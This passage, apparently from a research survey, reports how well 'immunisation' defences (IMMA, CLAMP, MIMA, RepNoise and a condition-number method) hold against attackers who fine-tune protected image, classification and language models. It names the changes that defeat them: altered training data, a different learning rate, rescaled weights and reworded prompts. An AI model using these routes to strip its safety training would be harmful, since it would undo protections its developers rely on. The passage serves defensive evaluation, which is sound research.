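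In the image-generation experiments, protection is the percentage by which immunisation reduces the attacker's success compared with an unprotected model. Zero means no protection, and a negative value means the immunised model is easier to adapt than the unprotected one. The experiments varied the attacker's training data, the training settings and the scaling of the weights. The table gives averages over five artists' styles.

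| Attacker | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| The one the defender expected | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Different and slightly altered training data | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Weights rescaled without changing the outputs | 8.1 | 9.6 |

The score of a third method, MIMA, which protects several styles at once, fell from 20.8 to −5.3 when the attacker changed only the learning rate. In image classification, small changes to the attacker's own training images eliminated the protection of a condition-number method on two of four data sets, though the method still scored 26.6 on a set of vehicle photographs.

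RepNoise similarly held against familiar data but failed on a related set, HEX-PHI. Rosati and colleagues restored the protection by training on examples of the new kind. Li and colleagues, however, immunised a model with five prompts instead of one, and the protection still fell sharply when the attacker used different wording. Matching the defender's learning rate to the attacker's did not restore it either.
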